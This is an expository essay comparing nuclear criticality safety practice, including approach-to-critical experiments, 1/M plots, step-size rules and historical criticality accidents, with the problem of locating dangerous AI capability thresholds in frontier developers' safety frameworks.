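# Finding dangerous AI capability thresholds by small experiments: the comparison with nuclear criticality safety

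## Critical mass, AI capability thresholds and the question of comparing them

Nuclear criticality safety is the engineering discipline of preventing accidental chain reactions in uranium, plutonium and other fissile materials. Too much of such material in the wrong arrangement can produce a sudden burst of fission, called an excursion. *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1992), a compilation of notes for a Los Alamos training course, includes the physicist Hugh Paxton's description of the field as "the art of avoiding a nuclear excursion". Its practitioners learned how much material is too much through experiments in which they approached the point of a self-sustaining reaction in measured steps. They keep factories below that point by set margins.

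Since 2023, several companies that build the most capable AI systems have written down levels of ability at which a system would need much stronger safeguards. They would like to know before a training run whether the resulting system will pass one of these thresholds. Whether small experiments could show this depends on how much the thresholds have in common with critical mass.

### Fission and the multiplication factor

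Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, for example, the nucleus may break into two lighter ones, releasing energy and usually two or three new neutrons. Some of these neutrons split other nuclei. Others escape through the surface of the material or are absorbed by nuclei without splitting them. Engineers express the balance between these outcomes as the multiplication factor, k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes.

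A small change in k makes a large difference after enough generations. Suppose that 1,000 nuclei split at the start:

| Generation | k = 0.9 | k = 1.0 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 810 | 1,000 | 1,210 |
| 3 | 729 | 1,000 | 1,331 |
| 10 | 349 | 1,000 | 2,594 |
| 50 | 5 | 1,000 | 117,391 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | about 13.8 million |

At k = 0.9 the reaction dies out after about 10,000 fissions in all, ten times the starting number. The sum 1 + k + k² + … equals 1/(1 − k), so at k = 0.99 the same start would yield a total of a hundred times the starting number. Experimenters track this amplification, called the subcritical multiplication M, as they approach the threshold. An assembly is subcritical when k is below 1, critical when k is exactly 1, and supercritical when k is above 1. "Critical" here does not mean dangerous, since a power reactor is critical whenever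 it runs at steady output.

How fast the chain reaction in a supercritical assembly grows depends on how far k is above 1. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* describes the first controlled chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago on December 2, 1942. The page accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who oppose building superhuman AI. In its account, Fermi brought k to about 1.0006. The radioactivity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, before Fermi shut the pile down.

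A chain reaction just above the critical state can take minutes to grow because a small share of its neutrons, about 0.65 percent for uranium-235, emerge seconds or more after the fission that led to them. In the narrow range where the multiplication factor k exceeds 1 by less than that share, the reaction cannot grow without these delayed neutrons, and a careful operator can keep up with it using a control rod. Past that range, beyond the point called prompt criticality, the reaction grows on the immediate neutrons alone and can do so faster than any person can respond.

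### What critical mass depends on

Critical mass is the smallest amount of a fissile material that reaches k = 1 in a given arrangement. The same material has many critical masses, depending on the arrangement.

Critical mass depends on shape because neutrons escape through surfaces. A sphere has the least surface for its volume, so it loses the fewest neutrons, while a thin slab or narrow column of the same material loses many more. Nearby water, concrete, paraffin or even a person can scatter escaping neutrons back, so an arrangement that is subcritical in open air may become critical when something comes near it. Composition also matters, starting with the proportion of fissile atoms. Hydrogen slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, while some other elements absorb neutrons. For a single unit, critical mass falls as an inverse power of density, according to Paxton's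 history in the Schlesser volume.

Neighbouring units complicate matters further because neutrons that leave one may enter the next. In 1947 Los Alamos staff tested this by building weapons capsules into arrays at various spacings, inside concrete enclosures that they closed by remote control. They then tried to generalise the results with a scheme that treated a whole array as one unit of reduced density. The scheme was faulty and agreed poorly with later measurements on arrays at Oak Ridge. Another specialist, Joe Thomas, had to modify it, though Paxton records that the original had at least erred on the cautious side. So even with well-understood physics, it took new experiments to show that a rule that fitted one family of arrangements did not fit another well.

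Shape, surroundings, composition and spacing all affect criticality through a single number, k, and the threshold is always k = 1.

### How developers build an AI system

A modern language model is a neural network, made up of many simple arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its architecture specifies which operations it uses and how the output of one feeds into others. Most current models use some version of the transformer, a design from 2017. Developers can make a model bigger without changing its architecture, so adopting a new architecture is a separate step. Compute is the amount of arithmetic a training run uses, and it grows with the size of the model and the quantity of data.

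Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answers slightly more probable. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations.

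Developers train models further after pretraining, and much of this training is reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Further training can give a model abilities, in programming for example, that its pretraining loss does not reflect.

Developers find out what the finished model can do by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark can't measure ability beyond its maximum score. OpenAI's model Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was also concerned that the test material might have leaked into the training data, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into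 prompts, tools or extra training to bring out the most a model can do.

### What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer's safety framework, or a rule, requires stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier definition by the developer Anthropic, in which reaching the level means that risk rises meaningfully under the existing safeguards and that they need to be upgraded accordingly. The developer is supposed to set the level in advance.

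OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and needs strong safeguards before release. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level opens a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent, and needs safeguards during development. The Critical level is the closer counterpart to criticality because a developer could cross it during an experiment.

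Astra is a current example. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On September 1, with more evidence from automated tests and expert assessments, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold, the first model it had placed there. OpenAI's staff reached that judgment by testing Astra itself. The definition has no equivalent of k = 1, so someone has to decide how many systems are "many" and what counts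 as hardened.

Other thresholds come closer to a number. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one test for automated AI research is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of the automation. For example, if a normal year brought a ninefold gain in compute and efficiency combined, a year at double pace would bring roughly an 81-fold gain (nine times nine). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that an earlier version of this threshold was worded quite precisely but did not indicate how Anthropic would measure it. It found no quantitative definition for the company's other thresholds. It has also become harder to judge whether a model is still below a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI-research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out with confidence required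 assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A dangerous capability also depends on its surroundings, somewhat as critical mass does. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares harm to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder leading up to it, with AI adding some of the missing rungs. A state laboratory starts much higher up than a novice, so the same model can bring the laboratory within reach of the gate and leave the novice far below. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A trial of laboratory work with 153 participants found no significant effect on whether they completed the steps. In the nuclear case, a single number, the multiplication factor k, would account for such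 differences in surroundings, whereas CSIS proposes measuring "distance to harm" separately for each kind of actor.

### The question and its five premises

A developer who wants to train a large model with a new architecture may not know whether it will pass a dangerous-capability threshold. The developer could try building small versions, measuring them, working out where the threshold lies and stopping short of it by a sensible margin. Criticality engineers do roughly this with fissile material. The method will carry over to AI only if five conditions that hold, or nearly hold, for a fissile assembly also hold for AI.

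1. One measurable quantity marks the distance to the threshold. For a chain reaction this is k. For AI it would have to be some score or loss that takes a known value at the point where the danger begins.
2. Small tests predict larger and newer systems. Neutrons obey the same laws in a small assembly as in a big one, and the open question is whether anything comparable holds between a small model and a large one, or between two architectures.
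3. A signal appears before the threshold. The amplification M climbs steeply as k nears 1, so an experimenter gets a warning while the assembly is still subcritical. An ability that arrived in a model with no earlier trace would give none.
4. A margin can be sized to the known error. Engineers who know how far their calculations have missed past measurements can stay at least that far away, whereas a developer without a record of such misses would be guessing at the distance.
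5. An accidental crossing can be survived. Paxton, in the foreword to the accident survey by McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000), in *A Review of Criticality Accidents*, recalls an operator at Los Alamos exclaiming "a disaster!" at an unplanned burst, with a quarter of a mile between the operators and the assembly. Nobody came to harm.

The premises depend on one another. A margin cannot be quantified without a way to measure the distance to the threshold, and a poor prediction is far more tolerable when the people running the experiment can survive an error.

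Developers already rely to some extent on small experiments to learn about large training runs. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI reported that it was holding back its largest planned RL run while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations. It restarted a large run ten days later. The smaller work was meant to study the model's behaviour, check safeguards and gather evidence of alignment, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend. This is a more modest aim than locating a threshold, but it still depends on small runs being informative about large ones.

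### Earlier comparisons of AI with chain reactions

The comparison between machine intelligence and nuclear criticality dates back at least to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which likened an idea presented to a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile from outside. Turing thought most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a few are supercritical and can develop an idea into a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be made supercritical too. He used the simile to answer the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do, but he described it as one of two "recitations tending to produce belief" and did not claim it was a convincing argument.

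Later writers applied the chain reaction to successive generations of machines rather than to ideas inside one mind. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, uses criticality to mean the point at which a model can train a stronger successor without humans, and that successor can build a stronger one still. Yudkowsky had made a similar comparison years earlier, and *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) examines what follows from it. Nuclear history contains two separate jumps. The first was in the power of explosives. In 1940 nobody had made one twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. The second occurs within a single pile, which goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as material accumulates. Yudkowsky's analogy concerns only the second, and Grace warns against inferring from the history of the bomb that AI progress is especially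 likely to be abrupt.

Even the pile is an imperfect analogy for self-improving AI. In a pile, the material and its arrangement set k, and the neutrons multiply, so an experimenter can adjust the material and watch the neutrons respond. In the simplest picture of self-improvement, intelligence both grows and sets its own rate of growth, so the experimenter has nothing separate to adjust. Most capability thresholds also involve no chain reaction. A model that passes OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold has reached a certain level of skill, but passing it doesn't imply that the skill will then keep growing by itself. Only the thresholds for AI research involve a feedback loop. Anthropic's doubling test, for instance, applies where continuing the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

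Other writers borrow from nuclear regulation rather than nuclear physics. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI and nuclear technology by their consequences, such as irreversible harm and dual use, and notes that AI spreads far more cheaply than fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure. *Taking control* (2023) argues that developers should have to demonstrate safety before they run critical experiments, and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 limit of 0.1 percent on added cancer risk near reactors. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) presents nuclear risk thresholds as a precedent that AI governance has failed to follow. These works address how much risk society should accept. Even after settling that question, a regulator would still need a way to tell how close a given system is to becoming dangerous.

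Few writers have examined whether the engineering practice, with its stepwise approach and margins, could serve as a method for AI. Among these comparisons, the Chicago page from If Anyone Builds It comes closest. It argues that Fermi's pile did no harm, despite having few visible safety measures and being in the middle of a city, because Fermi understood the reaction and had predicted its behaviour, down to which withdrawal of the control rod would make the neutron count climb without levelling off. It also argues that AI developers are very far from such understanding. The page acknowledges that Fermi could have been wrong, and gives the example of the Castle Bravo bomb test, which had three times its expected yield because the designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium was inert. It says much less about the measurements on smaller assemblies on which Fermi based his confidence.

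## How critical masses were measured

Experimenters measure a critical mass by a procedure called the approach to critical. They add fissile material to an assembly, or move its parts closer together, in small steps, and count neutrons after each step. The counts rise regularly enough as the assembly nears the threshold that the experimenters can work out where it lies before they reach it. Operators still do this for a new reactor, or after big changes to an old one, if they know its critical mass only from calculation. TU Dresden's *Critical Experiment* (2015), the instructions for an exercise on the university's training reactor, explains the method for students.

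### How a subcritical assembly multiplies neutrons

A subcritical assembly on its own contains almost no free neutrons to count, so experimenters put a neutron source in it, often a small capsule that emits neutrons at a steady rate. The assembly eventually holds M times as many neutrons as the source alone would maintain, where M is the subcritical multiplication, 1/(1 − k).

| k | M = 1/(1 − k) | 1/M |
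|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |

Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 8 to M. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99, a tenth of that distance, adds 80.

The neutron population takes time to settle after each step, and longer close to the threshold. In the simple formula that TU Dresden gives its students, the settling time is proportional to 1/(1 − k), so an assembly at k = 0.99 takes ten times as long as one at k = 0.9. An experimenter who counts too early will record too few neutrons and conclude that the assembly is further from critical than it is.

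### The 1/M plot

Experimenters plot the reciprocal, 1/M, against the amount of material and extend the line to zero to predict the critical amount. The reciprocal equals 1 − k, so it falls to zero at the threshold and is easier to extrapolate than M, which climbs without limit. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that 1/M is 0.5 with 10 units of material in place and 0.25 with 15. A straight line through those two points reaches zero at 20 units, so the experimenter can predict the critical amount with only three quarters of it in place.

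To calculate M, the experimenter would need to know how many neutrons the detector would count without fission, which is usually unknown. The usual solution, given in the US Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993), is to divide the starting count by each later count and plot the ratio. This stretches the vertical scale but doesn't change where the plot reaches zero, so experimenters can find the threshold without knowing the strength of the source, the sensitivity of the detector or k. They need one value of k from elsewhere only to convert their counts into k. TU Dresden gives its students a starting value of 0.945, for the reactor with its two halves fully apart, and they calculate every later value from that.

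*Critical Experiment Training at Sandia* (Harms, 2011) reports counts from a class that loaded fuel rods into a tank at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The table gives the readings from one of the two detectors and shows the amount of fuel as a percentage of the loading that turned out to be critical.

| Fuel loaded (% of critical) | First count ÷ current count | Predicted critical loading (%) |
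|---|---|---|
| 78.9 | 1.00 | – |
| 84.5 | 0.66 | 95.5 |
| 89.7 | 0.40 | 97.5 |
| 93.3 | 0.25 | 99.4 |
| 96.5 | 0.13 | 99.6 |
| 98.1 | 0.06 | 99.6 |
| 98.8 | 0.04 | 99.9 |
| 99.6 | 0.01 | 99.8 |

The amount of fuel grew by about a quarter over the experiment, and the count rate grew a hundredfold. The first prediction was less than 5 percent too low, and from the fourth onwards the error was under half a percent. Every prediction was too low, so an experimenter who relied on them would have been slightly too cautious. In another exercise, the class raised the water level around a fixed set of rods, and the first prediction was nearly a fifth too low, again on the safe side.

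### Step sizes and empty rooms

Facilities limit the size of each step. At Sandia, the next step goes halfway from the current loading to the predicted critical loading. TU Dresden also allows at most half the remaining distance, with a cap on any single step, and uses the nearest predicted threshold if its detectors disagree. *The Pajarito Site Operating Procedures for the Los Alamos Critical Experiments Facility* (Malenfant, 1991) limits each step so that 1/M falls by no more than half. These halfway and half-1/M rules are equivalent when the plot is straight. In the example above, an experimenter with 15 units in place would go to 17.5, then 18.75, then 19.375, and in principle would never reach 20. Operators cover the remaining distance with a fine control, such as a rod they can move smoothly.

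Malenfant also requires at least two counters. While an assembly is being closed for the first time, the crew must wait at least 30 seconds at each step so that they can watch the delayed neutrons build up. If any crew member is unhappy about safety, work stops until everyone is convinced it can continue.

People may add material by hand at Los Alamos only if there is clear evidence that M will not exceed 10 (k = 0.9), or that the new arrangement is one already shown to be safe. If nobody has measured the arrangement before, a counter must make a sound as neutrons arrive, so that the people stacking the material can hear the rate change. For anything closer to critical, they leave and a crew operates the machinery from a distant control room. A single key opens the gate to the experiment building and sets the control-room switch to remote operation. The switch holds the key throughout a remote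 run, so nobody can use it to open the gate.

Lab Manager's *'Criticality' Experiments Enhance Nuclear Safety, Security, and Effectiveness* describes a modern experiment at Los Alamos that followed this sequence. The team stacked layers of plutonium and plastic by hand, counting neutrons after each layer, until the count reached the level at which the rules required remote assembly. They then moved the stack to a machine that held it in two separate subcritical parts, went back to the control room and slowly raised the lower part towards the upper one.

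Malenfant warns that an assembly within the hand-stacking limit could still become supercritical if someone dropped it into a tub of water, which would reflect escaping neutrons back into it. The limit works only alongside simple precautions against flooding and against bringing heavy reflectors or other fissile material close. During the war, Los Alamos staff had worked by hand with no such limit on how near they could come to criticality. They stopped working by hand after a second fatal accident, as Paxton recalls in the Schlesser volume. Los Alamos then ran its experiments from a distance, while Oak Ridge and later Hanford used shielded cells.

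### How the plot can mislead

Predictions are somewhat wrong whenever the plot curves, and halving the remaining distance protects against such errors. TU Dresden distinguishes ideal, safe and dangerous shapes. The ideal plot is a straight line. On a safe curve, 1/M drops steeply at first and then more gently, so early predictions are too low, as they were at Sandia. On a dangerous curve, 1/M barely falls at first and then drops steeply. A straight line through the early points then reaches zero well beyond the true threshold, so criticality comes before the experimenter expects it.

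*Subcritical Multiplication* (Department of Energy, 1993) gives a mild case in a table of count rates for a reactor whose operators are withdrawing a control rod. Between rod positions 0 and 2, the rate rises only from 50 to 55 counts per second, and a line through the two corresponding values of 1/M reaches zero at position 22. Later points show that the reactor will go critical at about 13. An operator at position 2 who went halfway to the predicted threshold would stop at 12. The reactor would still be subcritical there, but 1/M would have fallen to about a ninth of its value at position 2, so the step would have badly broken the Los Alamos rule even though it seemed to comply when planned.

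A badly placed detector can cause larger errors. Some neutrons travel straight from the source to the detector without causing any fission, and they add a constant amount to every count. In the earlier example, M was 2 with 10 units in place and 4 with 15. If direct neutrons add 4 to each reading, the detector registers 6 and 8. A line through 1/6 and 1/8 reaches zero at 30 units, although the assembly still goes critical at 20. An experimenter who then added half the apparent remaining amount would reach 22.5 units, past the threshold. Malenfant therefore tells staff to place the source and the counters so that the counters mainly receive neutrons born in the assembly. A second counter in a different position also helps, because it is unlikely to be wrong by the same amount.

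The plot can also fail when the experimenter changes more than one thing at once. In one of the Sandia demonstrations, the staff brought two blocks of fuel rods together under water, one row at a time. After the first move, the predicted critical gap was 3.9 rows from one detector's readings and 2.1 from the other's. The blocks exchanged more neutrons as they came closer, which raised k. But closing the gap also squeezed out water, which had been slowing the neutrons and so making them more likely to cause fission. The count rates peaked at a gap of three rows and then fell, so both predictions were wrong. A wider gap was not always safer either. When the staff started with the blocks together and pulled them apart, the count in one detector rose twelvefold.

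Removing fuel can bring an assembly closer to critical. When the class took eight rods, less than 1 percent of the total, out of the interior of another array, water took their place and the count rate rose by a factor of more than two and a half. Both detectors gave nearly the same critical point in that exercise. A plot can locate the critical point even when intuition about adding or removing material is wrong, provided that the experimenter keeps making the same kind of change and watches the counts.

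### Crossing the threshold on purpose

An experimenter can do everything described so far without reaching the threshold. Critical experiment facilities routinely completed the approach, ran assemblies at k = 1 and slightly above it, and recorded the exact arrangement that produced criticality.

Reaching the critical state removes much of the uncertainty in the measurements. If an assembly keeps a steady neutron population with no source in it, k is 1, regardless of the detectors' position or sensitivity. A description of the assembly can then serve as a benchmark, a test case for which any method of calculation should give k = 1. *Reactor Laboratory Experiments at Kyoto University Critical Assembly* (Pyeon et al., 2025) explains that benchmark experiments use relatively simple shapes and compositions, with fresh fuel and no extra neutron absorbers, because their purpose is to test the calculation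 itself.

Critical-mass experiments can be used to test calculation methods developed long afterward. In early 1946 a team from Oak Ridge built some of the first critical assemblies at Los Alamos out of small blocks of uranium compound and plastic. The calculation methods of the time could not reliably handle this mix of blocks, so the results gave practical guidance but did not confirm the theory in detail. Paxton reports in the Schlesser volume that decades later a computer code gave k = 0.999 for one of these assemblies.

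Today's calculations rely on data of this kind. According to McLaughlin (1991), in *American National Standard ANSI/ANS-8.6, Safety in Conducting Subcritical Neutron-Multiplication Measurements In Situ*, specialists set margins even for operations far below critical using computer codes checked against measurements at the critical point. Nuclear engineers can be confident that they are below the threshold largely because others have reached it many times and recorded where it was. For the comparison with AI, this matters more than any rule about step size. A developer who approached a dangerous capability in small steps and always stopped short would be copying only part of the nuclear practice.

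Subcritical measurements alone provided some useful guidance. Between 1945 and 1955, staff at the Rocky Flats weapons plant and at storage sites made 1/M plots of weapons components in place, and derived storage limits from the plots that McLaughlin still considered valuable in 1991. Engineers also tested a fuel storage rack this way at Camp Century, a base in Greenland. However, readings taken far below the threshold can be hard to interpret. At a Hanford waste disposal site that contained plutonium, experimenters expected to confirm that the material was highly subcritical, but their first interpretation suggested that it might be close to critical. Analysis of later data showed that it was highly subcritical.

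The facilities could risk crossing the threshold because they had prepared for overshooting it. The foreword to the American Nuclear Society's standard *Conduct of Critical Experiments* (2000) says that staff often cannot fix the exact control settings in advance, since the experiment is meant to find them. It accepts a higher chance of an accidental excursion than anyone would tolerate in a power reactor, because critical assemblies hold no large stock of radioactive fission products and little stored energy, so a properly designed building and simple operating rules can protect people. The standard is still in force. The society's *ANS Issues a Response to an Inquiry on ANS-1-2000 (R2024)* (May 2026) confirmed that every assembly needs at least two automatic safety devices, each able to shut it down alone.

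Delayed neutrons also help, because they make the reaction grow slowly when an assembly is only slightly above critical. Suppose that a generation of immediate, or prompt, neutrons lasts a ten-thousandth of a second and that k is 1.001. If every neutron were prompt, the reaction would go through 10,000 generations in a second and grow about 22,000-fold. But about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission are delayed, by roughly 13 seconds on average. The average time between generations is then about 0.0001 + 0.0065 × 13, or 0.085 seconds, and the reaction takes around a minute to double. This averaging works only while k − 1 is much smaller than 0.0065.

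Engineers call the distance between critical and prompt critical a dollar and divide it into a hundred cents. *Technical Specifications for the Pajarito Site Critical Experiments Facility* (Malenfant and Paxton, 1980) required that most assemblies without a proven prompt-shutdown mechanism take at least five seconds to multiply their power by e, about 2.7. That keeps them more than 30 cents below prompt criticality and gives an operator time to respond. At the Kyoto facility, an alarm sounds if this time falls below 30 seconds. If it falls to 15 seconds, motors start driving in the control rods, and if it falls to 10 seconds, all the control and safety rods drop into the core.

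To limit the worst case, staff must establish before the Dresden exercise begins that the fully assembled reactor exceeds critical by no more than 0.3 percent, which is less than half a dollar of reactivity. The students take each measurement with the control rods out and again with them in, which gives two predictions. The finished core should be able to go critical with the rods out but stay subcritical with them in. If it would go critical even with the rods in, the operators must shut down at once and remove fuel.

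Los Alamos also had machines that went past prompt criticality on purpose, to produce short bursts of neutrons. Operators still raised the reactivity in steps beyond that threshold. On one machine, Godiva IV, they could exceed the highest reactivity previously reached by at most one cent at a time.

Nuclear weapons programmes also use the term "subcritical experiments" for a different kind of test. Scientists use explosives to shock plutonium in arrangements that cannot sustain a chain reaction. They do this to learn how the material in warheads behaves without carrying out a nuclear test, not to locate a critical mass.

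### What the method relied on

Before they began an approach to critical, experimenters knew that 1/M goes to zero at the threshold for every fissile material in every arrangement, so they could interpret even a first experiment with a new material. They could also usually change one thing at a time. TU Dresden describes the normal starting point as an almost complete system with a single free parameter. The fuel blocks at Sandia were an exception, because moving the fuel also moved the water.

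The counts also rose well before the assembly became critical. For a compact metal assembly, Malenfant equates an M of 10 with about three-quarters of the critical mass, so the counts have risen tenfold with a quarter of the material still to add. If the counts looked wrong, the experimenters could stop adding material, and the assembly would get no closer to critical while they decided what to do next.

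## What criticality accidents show

McLaughlin and colleagues describe 60 criticality accidents in their Los Alamos review of 2000. Of these, 22 happened in process plants, where workers dissolve, purify or shape fissile material and do not intend it to become critical. The other 38 happened in critical experiments or research reactors, where operators approach or cross the threshold on purpose.

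| Decade | Process plants | Experiments and research reactors | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1950s | 6 | 16 | 6 |
| 1960s | 11 | 13 | 7 |
| 1970s | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1980s | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1990s | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The table lists deaths under the decade of the accident. It puts one accident at Chalk River in Canada, which has no exact date, in the 1950s.

Nine of the 21 deaths resulted from accidents in process plants. None of the 22 plant accidents happened in storage or transport. In 21 of them the material was a solution or slurry, and in the other it was metal ingots. *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), by the American Nuclear Society's NCSD Education Committee, explains that mixing fissile material with a liquid greatly reduces the amount that can go critical, and that liquids leak and flow to unexpected places. The danger is very local, since everyone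 who died in a plant accident was within about a metre of it.

No later accident has been added to the list. According to the committee, the last reported accident anywhere was in 1999, and the last in the United States was in 1978. In March 2026, the society's website (ANS, 2026) still listed 22 recorded accidents, which matches the Los Alamos count for process plants.

Some accidents happened because nobody knew where the threshold was. In others, people had a sound limit but were wrong about the state of the system, such as how much material it held or what shape the material was in. Measuring critical masses more accurately helps prevent only the first kind of accident, since it doesn't help an operator who thinks a full vessel is empty. Small AI experiments would be meant to locate thresholds, so it matters how often accidents happened because the threshold was unknown.

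### Accidents during and after critical experiments

In August 1945 an experimenter working alone at Los Alamos was stacking heavy neutron-reflecting bricks by hand around a plutonium core. As he moved the last brick over the core, his counters showed that adding it would make the assembly supercritical. He pulled his hand back, but the brick slipped and fell onto the core. He pushed it off and took the stack apart, but died from the radiation 28 days later.

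Nine months later, another experimenter was showing colleagues how to bring the same core close to critical. He was lowering a beryllium half-shell over it, with one edge resting on the tip of a screwdriver, when the screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later, and seven other people in the room received radiation doses. Neither experimenter was wrong about the threshold, and the first had just read the warning on his counters, but they had no distance or machinery to protect them from a slip of the hand.

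Remote control removed that danger, but experimenters could still make mistakes as they approached criticality. At Hanford in November 1951, a team was approaching criticality with a plutonium solution by withdrawing a safety rod in steps. They overshot because they left too little time between steps. Nobody was hurt, but the solution contaminated the building, which was abandoned after a fire during the cleanup.

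A correctly performed approach to criticality could also fail. In March 1963 a team at Livermore was raising a uranium core, a little at a time, into a surrounding set of uranium rings and a reflector. Seven measurements went well and the eighth step seemed normal, but then the assembly suddenly became highly supercritical, and some of the uranium melted and burned. McLaughlin and colleagues report that the core was probably slightly off centre and had lifted one or more rings, which then settled into place around it. This moved the assembly closer to critical after the experimenters had stopped adding material. Everyone was behind heavy shielding, so nobody received a dangerous dose.

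In January 1958, an accident followed an experiment to measure critical parameters at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium and uranium plant in the Urals. After a fatal accident in April 1957, the staff had set up equipment to find the critical quantities for vessels like those in the plant. Until then they had relied on calculations, because no Soviet measurements applied directly to their equipment.

On the first working day of the year, the team finished an experiment and began draining the solution into narrow bottles, as the written procedure required. After filling some of the bottles, they judged that the solution left in the vessel was far below critical, so they decided to skip the rest of the tedious draining and pour it out by hand. They unbolted the vessel from its stand, and three of them lifted it. As they moved it, the liquid changed shape and their bodies reflected neutrons back into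 it, which made it critical. All three died within a week. A fourth member of the team, standing a few steps away, survived radiation sickness but lost her sight some years later.

The remaining solution had been subcritical while the vessel stood on its stand. The team mistakenly treated subcriticality as a property of the liquid alone, when it also depended on the liquid's shape and surroundings. Mayak then dismantled the equipment and ended the programme, so it could no longer replace estimated thresholds with measured ones.

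### Wrong records

Mayak's first known accident, in March 1953, began with an error in a log. Operators moved plutonium solution between small vessels, each with a limit on how much plutonium it could hold. In one row of seven, three vessels had to stay empty to separate the others. On the day of the accident, the log showed solution in two of those three, and several vessels were over the limit. The shift planned to transfer the contents of those two into another vessel that the log listed as empty.

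Even according to the records, this transfer would have exceeded the limit by about a quarter. It would still have left the receiving vessel with only about three quarters of the amount of plutonium that investigators later found to be critical. But the vessel already held unrecorded solution, which brought the total to slightly more than the critical amount. By the investigators' figures, the vessel would probably have stayed subcritical even with the unrecorded solution if the shift had kept the transfer within the limit.

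The operator beside the vessel saw the liquid foaming and felt that the vessel had become hot. He and a colleague moved the solution back, diluted it, divided it between two other vessels and carried on with the shift. Neither had training in criticality, and they did not report what had happened. The plant investigated only after the operator fell ill two days later. He lost both legs. Investigators never discovered who had made the unrecorded transfer.

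At Mayak in December 1965, the false information came from an operator's check. A supervisor had broken the rules by sending a uranium-rich batch of residue to furnaces reserved for residue with very little uranium. The laboratory measured the batch's uranium content correctly but wrote the result only in its own book. An operator preparing batches for the next stage noticed the figure was missing and telephoned for it. The batch was number 1726, but the laboratory read out the result for number 1826, which was about 138 times lower. The operator copied this figure onto the batch's card and label.

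The next day, an operator loaded part of the batch into a vessel, unknowingly exceeding the vessel's limit more than sevenfold. The vessel went critical 11 times before an engineer stopped the reaction by dropping in a ball of cadmium foil, which absorbs neutrons. Alarms had cleared the building early, and nobody received a serious dose.

Mayak had limits in force in both years, but the operators also needed to know what was in their vessels. The 1965 load was so far over its limit that a more precise estimate of the critical mass would not have prevented the accident.

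### New material in old equipment

A limit can also become wrong when the material changes. In October 1965, after more than a year of converting uranium to oxide, the Electrostal plant near Moscow switched to uranium with more than three times the proportion of fissile uranium-235. The staff knew that a smaller amount of the new material could go critical, and they stopped work for three days to clean the whole system. They also planned to install an extra filter to keep oxide out of the vacuum pump's water supply, but the plant restarted without it.

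Investigators later found that one of the two existing filters was missing and the other was loose. The procedure called for a water sample on every shift, which would have revealed the escaping oxide, but the staff had taken none since the restart. After 12 days, enough oxide had collected in a water vessel to go critical. Nobody was seriously exposed. The same lapses would have been less dangerous with the old material. The staff knew the threshold was lower but did not measure how close the system was to it.

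At a fuel plant in Novosibirsk, the equipment changed as well as the material. Two storage vessels there were flat and thin to keep their contents subcritical. The authorities had approved them for uranium of a certain enrichment, but the plant later switched to much more highly enriched uranium without consulting the regulator. In 1996 workers found that a uranium deposit had been building up for more than ten years in another vessel on the same line. They did not check the two storage vessels for deposits because the safety rules for those vessels did not require it.

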